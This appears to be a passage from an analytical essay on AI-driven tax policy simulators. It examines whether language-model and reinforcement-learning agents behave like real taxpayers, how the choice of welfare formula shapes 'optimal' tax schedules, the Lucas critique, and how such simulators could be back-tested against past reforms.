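Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, use a language model only as the planner. Their simulated households are neural networks trained to imitate households in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which interviews the same households several times. The planner, a DeepSeek model, proposes tax policies, tries them in the simulator and picks one. When the goal was to maximise GDP, it chose lower and flatter taxes than the same model did without the simulator. By 2025, simulated hours of work were 13.3% higher and GDP was 8.9% higher. When the goal was welfare, it raised taxes, and GDP was 11.1% lower than under the unaided model.

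The planner chose policies using the same simulator that produced its final scores. A planner that can test policies on the scoring system should outscore one that can't, so these gains show that the search works. Whether the lower taxes would raise real GDP depends on how closely the simulated households' responses match those of real households.

### What matching the census establishes

Karten and colleagues' fitted curve follows the US income distribution closely, which is useful because the best tax rates depend heavily on that distribution. But the survey only records what people earn under the present tax system, so it can't show what the same people would earn under a different one.

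*Income Taxes, Gross Hourly Wages, and the Anatomy of Behavioral Responses* (2025) estimates an elasticity of annual earnings of about 0.5 for Denmark's 1987 tax reform, while an earlier study by Kleven and Schultz put it at 0.1 for the same reform. Two simulated economies, one with each elasticity, could both match the census perfectly, so census data on incomes could not show which is right. With the values used earlier for the top bracket (a = 1.5 and G = 0), the Saez formula gives a top rate of 87% if the elasticity is 0.1 and 57% if it is 0.5.

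The Danish study also found that most of the response came through hourly wages. The elasticity was 0.37 for wages and 0.13 for hours worked, and the figure for hours was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Workers in the LLM Economist cannot respond through wages, because their skill is fixed and they can change only their hours.

Karten and colleagues also make some smaller assumptions in the calibration. They treat survey income as what a person earns in a 40-hour week, so a well-paid part-time worker looks the same as a badly paid full-time worker with the same income. They draw age, occupation and other traits separately, which only roughly preserves the correlations between these traits in real people.

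Mi and colleagues measured both levels and responses in their simulated households, and the results show a gap between the two. They trained the households on 2014–2018 data and tested them on 2020–2024 data. Simulated and real consumption overlapped by 94.9%, but each prediction adds an estimated change to what the household actually spent before, so most of the predicted level is known in advance.

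The changes themselves were much harder to predict. If guessing the average change for every household gives an error of 1, the model's error was 0.88 for consumption and 0.94 for hours of work. It also predicted too few people out of work, with 7.0% at zero hours in the simulation compared with 24.1% in the test sample. The GDP gain from lower taxes comes from longer hours, the response that this model predicts worst. Even if the model fit past changes better, it would still be open to the Lucas critique, the argument that relationships fitted to past data can break down when policy changes, because people adapt.

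### Do language models make human economic choices?

The best evidence in favour is Manning and Horton's *General Social Agents* (2025). They began with a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, plus a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. They gave GPT-4o instructions based on a theory of how many steps ahead people reason, and used fewer than 200 human choices to find the mixture of instructions that fitted best. They then generated 883,320 new games and had 4,500 people play 1,500 of them, chosen at random.

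In the average game, the instructed agents assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as the same model did without instructions. They also outperformed two standard theories, by factors of 1.38 and 1.48. The result is impressive because nobody had played these games before and the researchers had built the agents months earlier.

In the same experiments, agents based on historical figures or Myers–Briggs personality types could match human choices in one version of the game but failed on others. The LLM Economist's personas are closer to these agents. They are short biographies with opinions about tax, and Karten and colleagues did not fit them to data on how founders or teachers change their hours. Manning and Horton's method could in principle produce better simulated taxpayers, with instructions based on theories of work and tuned to past reforms, but a one-off game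 for small stakes is very different from deciding how much to work.

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) asked 43 language models to choose between an experienced and an inexperienced dishwasher, with and without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. The minimum wage shifted hiring toward experienced workers, as it had in a field experiment with real employers. The results match only in direction, and the shift was about three times as large when the prompt included the usual wage. A textbook rational employer would also prefer experience once both applicants cost the same, so the test can't distinguish human-like behaviour from simple rationality. The researchers have a financial interest in a company whose software runs such simulations, but they write that the results need confirming with real people.

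Language models do much worse at imitating particular individuals. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave models each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the resulting "twins" with the real people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation was 0.20, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the personal details. This doesn't rule out using language models to plan taxes, because a tax planner mainly needs to predict groups, but it suggests that a detailed persona adds less realism than it appears to.

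The evidence on how language models behave in markets is mixed. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) summarises two experiments from 2025. In one, language models priced assets more rationally than people do and produced smaller bubbles. In the other, their rationality was limited in ways similar to that of human traders, but they reproduced broad market trends only when they could remember at least three earlier steps.

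The most worrying result for tax simulators is that language-model agents given cash in one study spent almost none of it. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 agents in a simulated Nepalese town and gave 20 of them, chosen at random, 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen simulated days later, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money. By two measures they had spent 3% to 4% of it, compared with 20% to 50% for real households. The comparison is somewhat unfair because estimates for real households usually cover months, but the agents' spending was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Redistribution consists largely of payments like this one. If a simulator's households save them, its planner would not account for most of their effect on local businesses and jobs.

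The agents also ignored options they had. When tourist arrivals rose twelvefold, business revenue more than quadrupled, but wages barely moved and owners changed only about 0.3% of prices. Owners used the price-setting action about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues point out that the town's menus were sticky by design, and that a reminder in the prompt might change this. Simulated taxpayers could likewise overlook a way to avoid a tax, which would make the tax look less costly than it is.

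Regmi and colleagues then replaced the Qwen model behind the agents with one from OpenAI and kept the town the same. Every outcome they measured changed. Median wealth fell by 22.9%, and inequality rose by 5.8%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, although that test used only six matched pairs of runs. If the choice of model matters this much in a tax simulator, two finance ministries with the same census data and the same goal could get different tax schedules because they used different language models.

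## Choosing the goal the planner pursues

Researchers decide what counts as a good tax schedule when they write the planner's social welfare function, which the planner then uses to search through what can be billions of schedules. Zheng and colleagues list the freedom to choose any objective among the advantages of their method. But the "best" schedule is only the one that scored highest on a particular formula, so someone with different values could accept every detail of the simulation and still reject the tax.

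### The AI Economist's two objectives

Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two measures of welfare. The first is a weighted average of utility:

welfare = Σ ωᵢ × uᵢ, with ωᵢ proportional to 1/Cᵢ

- uᵢ is person i's utility, which rises with coins and falls with labour.
- Cᵢ is the number of coins the person has after tax and redistribution.
- ωᵢ is the person's weight, and the weights add up to one. Someone with 10 coins counts seven times as much as someone with 70.

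The second objective is equality times productivity. Productivity is everyone's coins added together, and equality comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount:

equality = 1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini

N is the number of people. In a group of four, the Gini index cannot exceed 0.75, so multiplying it by N / (N − 1) makes equality zero when one person has all the income. An easier way to get the same answer is to divide the average income gap between two people by twice the average income and subtract the result from one.

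Suppose four people end up with 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins. The average gap between two people is 30 and twice the average income is 50, so equality is 1 − 30/50, or 0.4. The score is total income times equality, or 100 × 0.4 = 40. A higher tax might leave them with 15, 15, 15 and 35. Total income would fall to 80, but equality would rise to 0.75 and the score to 60. Under a much heavier tax, everyone might have 12. Equality would then be 1, and the score would be 48.

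The formula therefore ranks the last economy above the first, although it produces less than half as much. Three people are slightly better off in it, with 12 coins instead of 10, but the fourth has 58 fewer. Some people would accept that trade, but many would not.

The reason for this ranking is easier to see when the formula is rearranged. For four people, the score equals twice the poorest person's income, plus 4/3 of the second-poorest person's, plus 2/3 of the third-poorest person's, plus nothing for the richest. If the richest person's income rises from 70 to 700, the score stays at 40. In a larger population, the weights fall evenly from 2 for the poorest person to 0 for the richest. The richest person's income matters only as something to tax, which is the same judgement as setting G to zero in the Saez formula.

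*Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings* (2023) traces one such measure, average income times one minus the Gini index, to work from 1978 and 1981. The measure is attractive in that it never falls when money moves from a richer person to a poorer one. But it weights incomes by rank alone, so moving a coin from the richest person to the poorest raises it by the same amount whether the gap between them is ten coins or ten thousand.

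### Value choices that look technical

Later researchers, including Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, have reused the product of equality and productivity, sometimes with changes. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, simulated governments that compete for capital and multiplied the logarithm of output by one minus the Gini index. They say they used the logarithm for "numerical stability".

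Even a small change to the formula can alter which economy scores highest. The table applies five formulas to the same three economies. Scores are comparable only within a row. The utility rows use the AI Economist's formula but leave out labour.

| Objective | 10, 10, 10, 70 | 15, 15, 15, 35 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | 40 | **60** | 48 |
| The same, without N / (N − 1) | 55 | **65** | 48 |
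| Log of output × (1 − Gini) | 2.53 | 3.56 | **3.87** |
| Utility, inverse-income weights | 7.56 | **10.35** | 7.50 |
| Utility, equal weights | **12.99** | 11.55 | 7.50 |

Each of the three economies comes first under at least one objective. Removing the N / (N − 1) term, which looks like a statistical correction, is enough to put the first economy ahead of the last. (The correction fades as the population grows, but the AI Economist had only four or ten taxpayers.)

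The logarithm has a larger effect because it makes big losses of output look small. With it, four people with 4 coins each would score 2.77, more than the first economy, even though each of them is poorer. This example illustrates the formula and is not one of Guo and colleagues' results, since their index includes wealth as well as income. The score also depends on the unit of currency. Doubling output from 100 to 200 coins raises the logarithm by 15%, but by only 7.5% if the same output is counted in hundredths of a coin.

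Labels can also hide a value choice. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues used "utilitarian" for equal weights and listed inverse-income weights separately, but in their 2022 paper they called the inverse-income version utilitarian. A reader who knows the usual meaning of the word would expect the 2022 goal to match the last row of the table, where the most unequal economy ranks first, but it matches the row above.

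Karten and colleagues divide each worker's utility by pre-tax income, so measured welfare can rise even when a worker produces less and is worse off. For example, a worker who earns 10 and has a utility of 100 adds 10 to welfare. If the worker cuts back to earning 5 and lives partly on the tax rebate, with a utility of 60, that contribution rises to 12.

### What happened when researchers changed the goal

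Zheng and colleagues found that the AI Economist's planner set similar tax schedules under both objectives when the simulated village had four taxpayers. With ten, the schedules diverged, especially on incomes between 9 and 160 coins, and rates were lower overall when the planner maximised equality times productivity. The similarity with four taxpayers is therefore weak evidence that a ministry could leave the goal vague.

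*TaxAI* (2023), a simulator calibrated to a US survey of household finances, lets researchers choose GDP growth, lower inequality, higher welfare or a mixture of these as the planner's goal. When one learning algorithm maximised GDP, households worked more and consumed less. Their extra savings gave firms more capital, so output rose. Average yearly utility, measured on a scale where zero has no special meaning, was 8.7 for the richest tenth of households and −25.6 for the poorest half. The paper concludes that the algorithm achieved high GDP at the expense of social welfare.

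The conflict also appeared when the goal was welfare. The algorithm with the highest welfare score produced about a sixth as much GDP per person as the algorithm with the highest GDP. Mi and colleagues' language-model planner likewise cut taxes to raise GDP and raised them to improve welfare. A legislature that used any of these systems to find "the optimal tax" would first have to choose which goal it should pursue.

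### What the formulas leave out

The equality-times-productivity objective has no term for labour. If everyone worked 60 hours a week instead of 40 and earned a tenth more, the score would rise by a tenth. The utility objective does count labour. Neither objective includes public services, because the simulation returns all revenue in equal shares, and spending on a school or a court would only reduce those shares. Both also leave out future generations, since a run ends after ten tax years and nothing afterwards affects the planner's reward.

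Researchers could add most of these things to a bigger simulator. Desert and liberty are harder to add, because they concern how people came to have their incomes. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a distribution is just if people acquired and exchanged their property fairly, however unequal the result. A formula based only on final incomes can't capture that view, because it gives the same score to 70 coins from years of work and 70 coins from a lucky starting position.

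Saez and Stantcheva (2014), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, make a similar criticism of standard tax theory. They note that it cannot distinguish earned income from luck, or capture the principle that the state should treat people with the same income alike. For instance, taxing tall people more because they tend to earn more might raise total utility, but most people would consider it unfair. The AI Economist avoids this particular problem because everyone faces the same schedule, but the researchers imposed that rule themselves, and the planner's objective does not reward it.

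Saez and Stantcheva (2016) propose letting the weights on different people reflect ideas of fairness directly. An extra dollar for someone who earned their income could count for more than a dollar for someone who was lucky. This works for judging a small reform but can fail as a goal for a planner. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) proves that weights which are not essentially utilitarian can produce cycles, in which tax A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximise, and no way of scoring the three taxes can reproduce such a cycle.

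A simpler option is to treat some values as limits on which policies the planner can choose. A legislature could forbid marginal rates above 60%, or any tax that depends on height, and let the planner maximise welfare within those rules. This protects a value only as far as the rules specify, but many constitutional rights work similarly.

### A state that never stops optimising

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, ask what would be wrong with a system that achieved its goal. In their thought experiment, a country broadly agrees that it should reduce economic inequality. The government decides how to measure inequality, which parts of the tax system a program may change, and what data the program may use. The program then tries different taxes on the real population, observes how people respond, and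 keeps revising the policy.

This is the purest form of delegated use, and Mökander and Schroeder do not recommend it. They also say it is some way off, because the program would need nearly every financial transaction to be digital and linked to a national database, which even Sweden does not have. They add that the goal would need a constraint to stop the program from levelling everyone down, the danger that the logarithm above illustrates.

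They raise three objections, none of which depends on a malfunction:

1. The system pursues one value at the expense of others. Reducing inequality as far as possible restricts people's freedom over their own resources, and the program has no reason to stop at a compromise.
2. It overrides citizens' sense of what they owe each other. People may pay tax as a contribution to a shared society, while the program treats them as sources of revenue whose behaviour it can learn to manage.
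3. It undermines the idea that people determine their own ends. A program that shapes taxpayers' attitudes as well as their bills can change the very preferences that are supposed to direct it.

The first objection is correct about a program with a single goal, but it applies less to one with several goals and firm limits. Ordinary tax laws also favour some values over others, but legislators can renegotiate them every year, whereas the program would keep pursuing the same objective until somebody changed it.

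The second is only partly specific to AI. An economist who sets G to zero already treats top earners only as a source of revenue, and Mökander and Schroeder accept that their system would intensify an old trend in bureaucracy. Continuous experiments would be new, however. To learn which tax works best, the program would have to tax similar people differently or keep changing what the same people pay. Mökander and Schroeder cite research by Steinmo and D'Attoma finding that people obey laws more readily where the rules are clear and consistently applied, so the experiments could reduce the compliance the tax depends on.

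The third objection is the most serious for delegated use, because a vote to approve the system means less if the system has influenced the voters. The objection is weak against a planner trained in a simulator, where the taxpayers' preferences are fixed and no real person is part of the experiment. If a ministry used such a planner for advice, the first objection would still apply to its choice of formula, but it could avoid most of the other two.

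### Does writing down the goal help democratic debate?

Mökander and Schroeder also see a benefit in using an optimising program, because it forces the government to state what taxes should achieve. Most citizens can discuss that goal, though few can follow the technical details of tax policy. Coyle and Weller, in *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges* (2020), similarly argue that explicit objectives may expose trade-offs that policymakers had left obscure.

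Politicians often have good reasons to leave their goals unclear. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* points out that it can be desirable in politics to avoid stating conflicting aims precisely. Two parties may both vote for a top tax rate of 40%, one to fund hospitals and the other to prevent a rate of 45%. They can agree on the tax without agreeing on a welfare function, and requiring them to settle the function first might prevent them from passing any law.

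The same article describes an exam-grading algorithm whose designers wanted to prevent grade inflation, an aim they had not announced beforehand. This aim conflicted with fairness to individual pupils, particularly those who had worked hardest to overcome disadvantages. The algorithm needed a precise goal, but that did not lead to a public debate about it. The legal scholars Cuéllar and Huq likewise warn in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (2022) that when a learning algorithm forms part of a law, the human judgements move to the design stage, where the public may not see them.

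The tax simulators provide evidence for both sides. Anyone can read the AI Economist's formulas because the researchers published them, and the table above depends on them. A legislator who read "equality times productivity", however, would probably not guess that the richest person's income has a weight of zero. Publishing a formula makes debate possible, but officials would still have to translate it into examples that people can argue about.

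### Voting on goals and comparing results

One response is to let the public choose the objective. Karten and colleagues' simulated workers voted on who should be the planner, not on what the planner should maximise. *Who Should Get Money?* (2024) comes closer. It develops a way to measure how much members of the US public value an extra dollar for different people, and finds that the public's weights favour the poor more than existing US taxes and transfers do. A planner given these weights would probably redistribute more than Congress has chosen to. That is useful for Congress to know, but an average of survey answers hides disagreement and doesn't carry the authority of a vote.

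Legislators could also leave part of the formula to analysts. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* separates weights that reflect how much more a dollar helps a poor person from weights that express extra moral concern for the poor, and argues that democratically accountable decision makers should choose the second kind. The AI Economist's utility objective combines the two. Because each extra coin adds less utility than the last, one more coin gives about 1.6 times as much utility to someone with 10 coins as to someone with 70. The inverse-income weights multiply that ratio by seven. Most of the priority for the poor therefore comes from the moral weights, which the researchers chose.

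A more modest safeguard is to report every proposed schedule under several objectives. Simulated taxpayers facing a fixed schedule maximise their own utility whatever the planner's goal, so analysts can calculate all the scores from the same run. If one schedule does well on every measure, legislators can worry less about the choice of objective. If it scores best on only one, they know that adopting it means endorsing that measure. The report should also give total income and the incomes of poor, middle and rich households, since few people know how to interpret a welfare score of 48. Analysts would still choose which objectives to include, and a schedule could score best on all five in the table while violating a principle, such as desert, that none of them measures.

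## Whether simulated taxpayers respond as real ones do

Even if legislators agreed on what a tax should achieve, a planner could still recommend the wrong rates because its simulated taxpayers react differently from real ones. Economists have argued about a version of this problem since the 1970s, and *The AI Economist* says its method avoids it.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticized the way governments forecast the effects of their policies. Economists fitted equations to past data and used them to predict what would happen under a new policy. Lucas argued that people had behaved as they did partly because of the old policy, so the equations could fail once the policy changed.

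The best-known example involves inflation and unemployment, which had tended to move in opposite directions. Gupta and Imas (2026) recount in *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?* that policymakers believed they could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once workers expected higher inflation, they demanded higher wages and firms hired fewer of them, so countries had both high inflation and high unemployment. A few years later, Sims (1982) wrote in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* that academic macroeconomists regarded the conventional methods as discredited.

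Suppose a government raises the top tax rate for two years only. Many executives would delay their bonuses until the rate fell, and an economist studying those two years would measure a large elasticity. If the government then made the higher rate permanent, executives would have no reason to wait, and that elasticity would overstate the response.

Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the simulated taxpayers adapt along with the policy. *ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar answer for a simulator in which households, firms, the central bank and the government can all learn.

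This is half right. The taxpayers do work out new behaviour under each tax schedule, so nobody has to carry an old elasticity over to a new policy. But they work it out from things the researchers assumed:

- Preferences. Every taxpayer in the AI Economist's village has the same utility formula and the same labour costs. Zheng and colleagues chose the labour costs and skills so that taxpayers would need to be strategic and the income distribution would roughly match that of the US in 2018. Neither aim involves how strongly real people react to a tax.
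- Skills. These are fixed during a run, so a high tax cannot discourage anyone from training for a better job.
- Information. Taxpayers always know the current rates, and they also see a list of what everyone earned the year before, with the names removed.
- Actions. Taxpayers can move, trade, build or do nothing, and they cannot hide income.

An error in any of these affects every rate the planner learns. The clearest example is the one-step economy, where the exponent of 3.5 in the utility formula fixes the elasticity at 1 / (3.5 − 1), or 0.4. An exponent of 5 would make the elasticity 0.25, and an exponent of 3 would make it 0.5. Those two elasticities gave top rates of 73% and 57% in the earlier example. If training succeeded perfectly in both economies, the gap between their top rates would come entirely from the researcher's choice of exponent.

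Searching for the best tax schedule can make such errors worse. The planner looks for the schedule with the highest score, and a schedule can score well because it suits the economy or because the simulator underestimates the harm it does. The more schedules the planner tries, the more chances it has to find one whose harm is underestimated.

### What it would take to answer the critique

In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, Fernández-Villaverde (2020) argues that machine learning fitted to past data cannot evaluate most new policies. He says this requires a structural model, which specifies people's preferences, the available technology and what each person knows, so that economists can recalculate people's best response under a new policy.

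His example is his own commute from Philadelphia to Boston. An airline could learn from his past purchases how sensitive he is to the price of a business-class ticket. If it then changed its rules to make a free upgrade more likely, he would start to gamble on an upgrade at a lower business-class price. The airline could not learn how much lower from his past purchases, because that depends on how he feels about risk.

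The AI Economist has the form that Fernández-Villaverde asks for. Its preferences, technology and information are all explicit, and reinforcement learning is used only to calculate responses. But it lacks evidence that these assumptions describe real people. He also wants the model to include the chance that policymakers will change their minds. Simulated taxpayers train alongside the planner for so long that they can learn how it tends to set taxes, while real taxpayers would have to guess how long a new tax schedule will last.

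He accepts that machine learning can help estimate structural models, and describes one way to connect such a model to evidence. Researchers run an experiment on a small group, adjust the model until it reproduces the result, and then use the full model to predict what would happen if everyone were affected. The same approach could work with past tax reforms, although it still relies on the model for everything the evidence does not cover.

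Gupta and Imas recently tested whether a neural network can learn the structure for itself. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on data from a standard macroeconomic model, then used it to predict the effects of shocks under settings that were not in the training data. It usually got the direction of the first effect right and the size roughly right, and its forecasting error was about a tenth that of a simple regression of the kind Lucas criticised. But its predictions swung too much over time, and Gupta and Imas conclude that the Lucas critique still applies.

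In *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, the blogger kawine calls the result a proof of capacity. A simulated economy can supply unlimited data, but there has been only one Great Recession and one COVID shock, and major tax reforms are also rare. Kawine proposes instead using models that reason in language and can read about a policy before it takes effect. That approach would depend on how well language models stand in for people.

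In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) ran a larger test on eight simulated economies whose true equations were known. In one of them, a transformer trained under a single government spending rule had a prediction error below 0.1 while that rule stayed in force. Under a new rule, the error rose to 2.9. When Xu trained the same network on data generated from the true equations under many different rules, the error fell to 0.3. In several other economies, the new policy kept conditions within the range of the original training data, and the networks' predictions were much more accurate without extra data.

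The improvement is of limited use for tax policy. Xu points out that the new rules in the test lay within the range covered by the extra training data, so the networks did not have to extrapolate. They could learn the right responses because their data came from equations that were true by construction. Nobody has the true equations for a real economy, and a network trained on incorrect equations would reproduce the wrong responses just as accurately.

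There is a case for worrying less about small changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that a modest intervention may be safe to analyse with past data, because the public would take a long time to notice that policy had changed. The argument fits interest rates better than taxes, since a new tax rate is public from the start. According to Brookings, though, existing tax models are relatively accurate near current policy because small changes produce small reactions. So a learned policy that moved one rate by two points would carry much less risk than a schedule with its highest rates in the middle of the income range.

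### A realistic economy

Brookings names two hurdles for simulated taxpayers that learn how to behave, and the first is to build an economy realistic enough to make their behaviour informative. It would need governments and markets for jobs, housing, education, finance, and care for children and the elderly. This is a huge job, and economists have not sustained earlier attempts. Sandia National Laboratories in the US built a large simulation called ASPEN in the late 1990s, but Brookings found no sign that public versions had attracted enough support to continue. Companies such as Google and LinkedIn hold data that would help, but combining it would create privacy risks.

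Newer simulators have filled some of the gaps. ABIDES-Economist has households that save and borrow, and firms that set prices and wages. Dwarakanath and colleagues took many of its settings from published research because no public dataset follows individual agents in the way they needed, and they acknowledge that such models are hard to calibrate to real data. *TaxAI* includes firms and financial intermediaries, and describes its simulator as the most realistic one for optimal tax policy.

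A simulation built from realistic parts can still respond unrealistically to taxes. Rawat describes a 2025 study in which a planner trained in TaxAI produced four times the GDP per person achieved under the Saez formula and nineteen times that achieved under the 2022 US federal schedule. No change to income tax rates could plausibly make Americans nineteen times as productive, so the result is better evidence of a flaw in how the simulated economy responds to taxes than of a much better tax policy.

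### Taxpayers who are too rational

The second difficulty is making simulated agents behave like people. Brookings describes learned agents as "preternaturally rational" and notes that human players, even with extra on-screen guidance, often achieved lower utility in the AI Economist's game than the trained agents did.

Zheng and colleagues reply that it is reasonable to assume taxpayers behave rationally, because people have a lot of money at stake and face the same decision every year. The researchers also regard rational behaviour as a useful benchmark, and say that their framework could accommodate less rational taxpayers.

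This defence is good for wealthy people with accountants. It is weaker for everybody else, because a person might file 45 tax returns in a working life, while the simulated taxpayers trained through millions of tax years. Someone on a fixed salary may also gain little from understanding a marginal rate, since they have few ways to act on it.

The kind of mistake people make also matters. Suppose a tax schedule, loosely like the one the AI Economist's planner learned, charges 10% on income up to 39 coins, 60% from there to 160, and 20% above that. A builder who earns 300 coins pays 104.5 in tax, an average rate of about 35%, but would pay only 20% of the next coin. The schedule works as intended only if the builder responds to the 20% rate and keeps working. A real taxpayer who confused the two rates would think that tax would take more than a third of the next coin, and might stop earlier.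 The schedule would then raise less money than it did in the simulation. The same confusion wouldn't affect a single flat rate, at least before any rebate, because the average rate and the rate on the next coin would be equal.

One way to make simulated agents behave more like people is to train them less. Rawat describes work by Kaplowitz (2025) on a simulated household that learns about its income from only fifty quarters of experience. In real data, unemployed households that previously had few assets spent about 50 cents of each stimulus dollar, and those that previously had more spent about 34 cents. The simulated households showed a gap of roughly the same size. Standard models of fully rational households struggle to explain this gap together with other patterns. The result is encouraging, but nobody has yet tested whether these households still behave realistically inside a complete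 economy, where their saving would affect everyone else.

Very rational agents are still useful for finding loopholes. If a simulated taxpayer discovers a legal way to avoid a tax, a real accountant may discover it too. A ministry could therefore use very rational agents to look for weaknesses in a draft law and more realistic ones to estimate how much revenue the law would raise.

### Responses the simulators leave out

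A tax can look better in a simulator than it would be in practice because the simulated taxpayers have no way to escape it. Adding a way to escape usually lowers the best tax rate, but how much depends on who can use it and where the money goes.

Some real taxpayers evade tax, but Zheng and colleagues' simulated taxpayers report all their income. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people fail to report about 1% of wages from which employers withhold tax, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports to the government, such as much of the income from small businesses. The simulated planner would therefore overestimate the revenue from a group with many self-employed people, and underestimate how unfair the tax is between those people and employees on the same income. Other researchers have simulated tax compliance by small businesses and calibrated taxpayers' behaviour to real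 experiments, but Zheng and colleagues note that this work did not include a planner that adapts at the same time as the taxpayers.

High earners can also turn salary into company profits. The top US tax rate is 37% on personal income and 21% on corporate profits. If an owner leaves $100,000 in the company instead of taking it as salary, the immediate income tax falls from $37,000 to $21,000, though more tax may be due when the owner takes the money out. A simulator with no companies would miss this $16,000 loss in revenue. One that treated the missing salary as income that was never earned would overstate the loss as $37,000.

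Capital gains add a problem of timing. In 1986, Congress raised the top rate on long-term gains from 20% to 28%, starting the following year. Many investors sold before the increase, and Americans' reported gains rose from about $172 billion in 1985 to $328 billion in 1986, then fell to $148 billion in 1987. Much of that fall came from investors selling earlier, so comparing only 1986 and 1987 would exaggerate how much the tax shrank its base. The AI Economist's taxpayers can shift income between years, but they own no shares, and their coins give them utility without ever being spent. The simulation therefore cannot show whether a tax would reduce saving or only delay sales.

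Migration can matter more than any of these for a small group. In 1991, Denmark began letting highly paid foreign recruits pay a low flat tax rate for three years. Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2014), in *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners*, found that the scheme doubled the number of highly paid foreigners relative to those who earned slightly too little to qualify. They estimated that the number of such foreigners rises by 1.5% to 2% when the share of total income they keep rises by 1% (an elasticity of 1.5 to 2).

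Migration can have a large effect on the best tax rate, because the government loses all the tax that a person who leaves would have paid. If the top earners in the earlier example, whose income averages $1.2 million, each pay $440,000 in tax, raising the top rate from 40% to 41% costs each of them $8,000, or about 1.05% of what they keep. The government gained $6,000 per person in that example, after allowing for lower reported income. But if their migration elasticity is 1.5, about 1.6% of them leave or never come, which costs the government about $6,900 per original taxpayer, so the increase loses money overall. Most citizens are much less mobile than foreign recruits, and at an elasticity of 0.2 the loss from migration would be only about $900. A simulator that leaves out migration would therefore be roughly right about most citizens but badly wrong about foreign recruits.

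Employers' wage setting can bias the rate in either direction. In the study of Denmark's 1987 reform discussed earlier, most of the response came through hourly wages. If simulated workers could change only their hours, the elasticity in the simulation would be about 0.13, and the top rate would be 84% instead of 57% (again with a = 1.5 and G = 0).

But the lower figure is right only if people's higher wages reflect extra output. Some high earners may instead respond to lower taxes by bargaining harder for money that would otherwise go to colleagues or shareholders. Discouraging that bargaining does society much less harm than discouraging work. *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva, 2014) showed that if bargaining accounts for 0.3 of an elasticity of 0.5, the best rate rises from 57% to 83%. A simulator that left out wages would then arrive at almost the right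 rate by luck.

Household decisions affect the middle of the tax schedule more than the top. In a country that taxes couples jointly, as the US usually does, a parent who returns to work pays tax from the first dollar at a rate that depends on their partner's income. Childcare may take much of what is left of their pay. The AI Economist's taxpayers all live alone, so its planner could put the highest rates on middle incomes without causing any second earners to leave work. Adding couples would probably make those rates less attractive.

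People can also respond to a tax through politics. They may lobby for an exemption, vote for a party that promises to repeal the tax, or move their money in the hope that the next government will. The workers in the LLM Economist can vote for a different planner, but they cannot campaign for a deduction that helps only their own industry. A tax schedule that scores well over ten simulated years could therefore be repealed after two years in practice, or pass with so many exemptions that its rates no longer reflect what people pay.

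Most of these omissions make simulated taxpayers too easy to tax, which biases learned rates upward. But the assumed preferences bias rates downward, because they make the villagers in the AI Economist more responsive than real taxpayers seem to be. The villagers' measured elasticity was about 0.87 even without most of these ways to avoid tax, compared with the 0.25 that the Tax Policy Center uses for the very highest US incomes. Nobody can tell from the simulation which error is larger, so the omissions alone do not show that learned rates are too high.

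### Testing a simulator on a past reform

A back-test could settle some of this. It checks whether a model that has only earlier data can predict what a real reform did. For a tax simulator, it might work as follows:

1. Researchers choose a reform with good records before and after it, such as Denmark's in 1987, and set aside everything that happened afterwards.
2. They fit the simulator to the earlier data, including evidence on how people responded to previous tax changes, and then fix its settings.
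3. They train the taxpayers under the old law and check that incomes, hours and revenue look right.
4. They switch to the new law and let the taxpayers adapt. The planner plays no part, since the rates are the ones the legislature actually passed.
5. They publish the predicted changes for each income group and year, and only then compare them with the best estimates of what the reform caused.
6. They make the same predictions with an ordinary microsimulation model, to see whether the learning taxpayers add anything.

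The comparison has to use changes in income, since matching income levels is weak evidence about responses. Suppose a reform cut the top rate from 50% to 40%, so high earners kept 20% more of each extra dollar. A simulator with a taxpayer elasticity of 0.87 would predict a rise of about 17% in their reported income, while a conventional model with an elasticity of 0.25 would predict about 5%. If the real increase was 6%, the conventional model would be the better guide, even if the simulator was more sophisticated.

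Even a good back-test would leave doubts. Other things change in the same year as a tax, so economists need a comparison group to estimate a reform's effect. Their estimates often disagree, as they did for Denmark's 1987 reform. Researchers also usually know how a famous reform turned out and may unintentionally adjust their model to match. This bias is harder to prevent with language models, which have processed text about the outcome and could repeat it instead of predicting it. The same simulator can also produce different results from one run to the next. Rawat describes a simulated economy of 100 workers, ten firms and a government, which settled into several qualitatively different outcomes. Researchers would therefore need to publish the full range of results from repeated runs.

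As of early December 2026, no research group is known to have published a back-test of a learning-based simulator on a past income tax reform. Karten and colleagues' match to census data is not a back-test of this kind. Mi and colleagues' test on later survey data is closer, but it did not isolate the effect of a tax reform.

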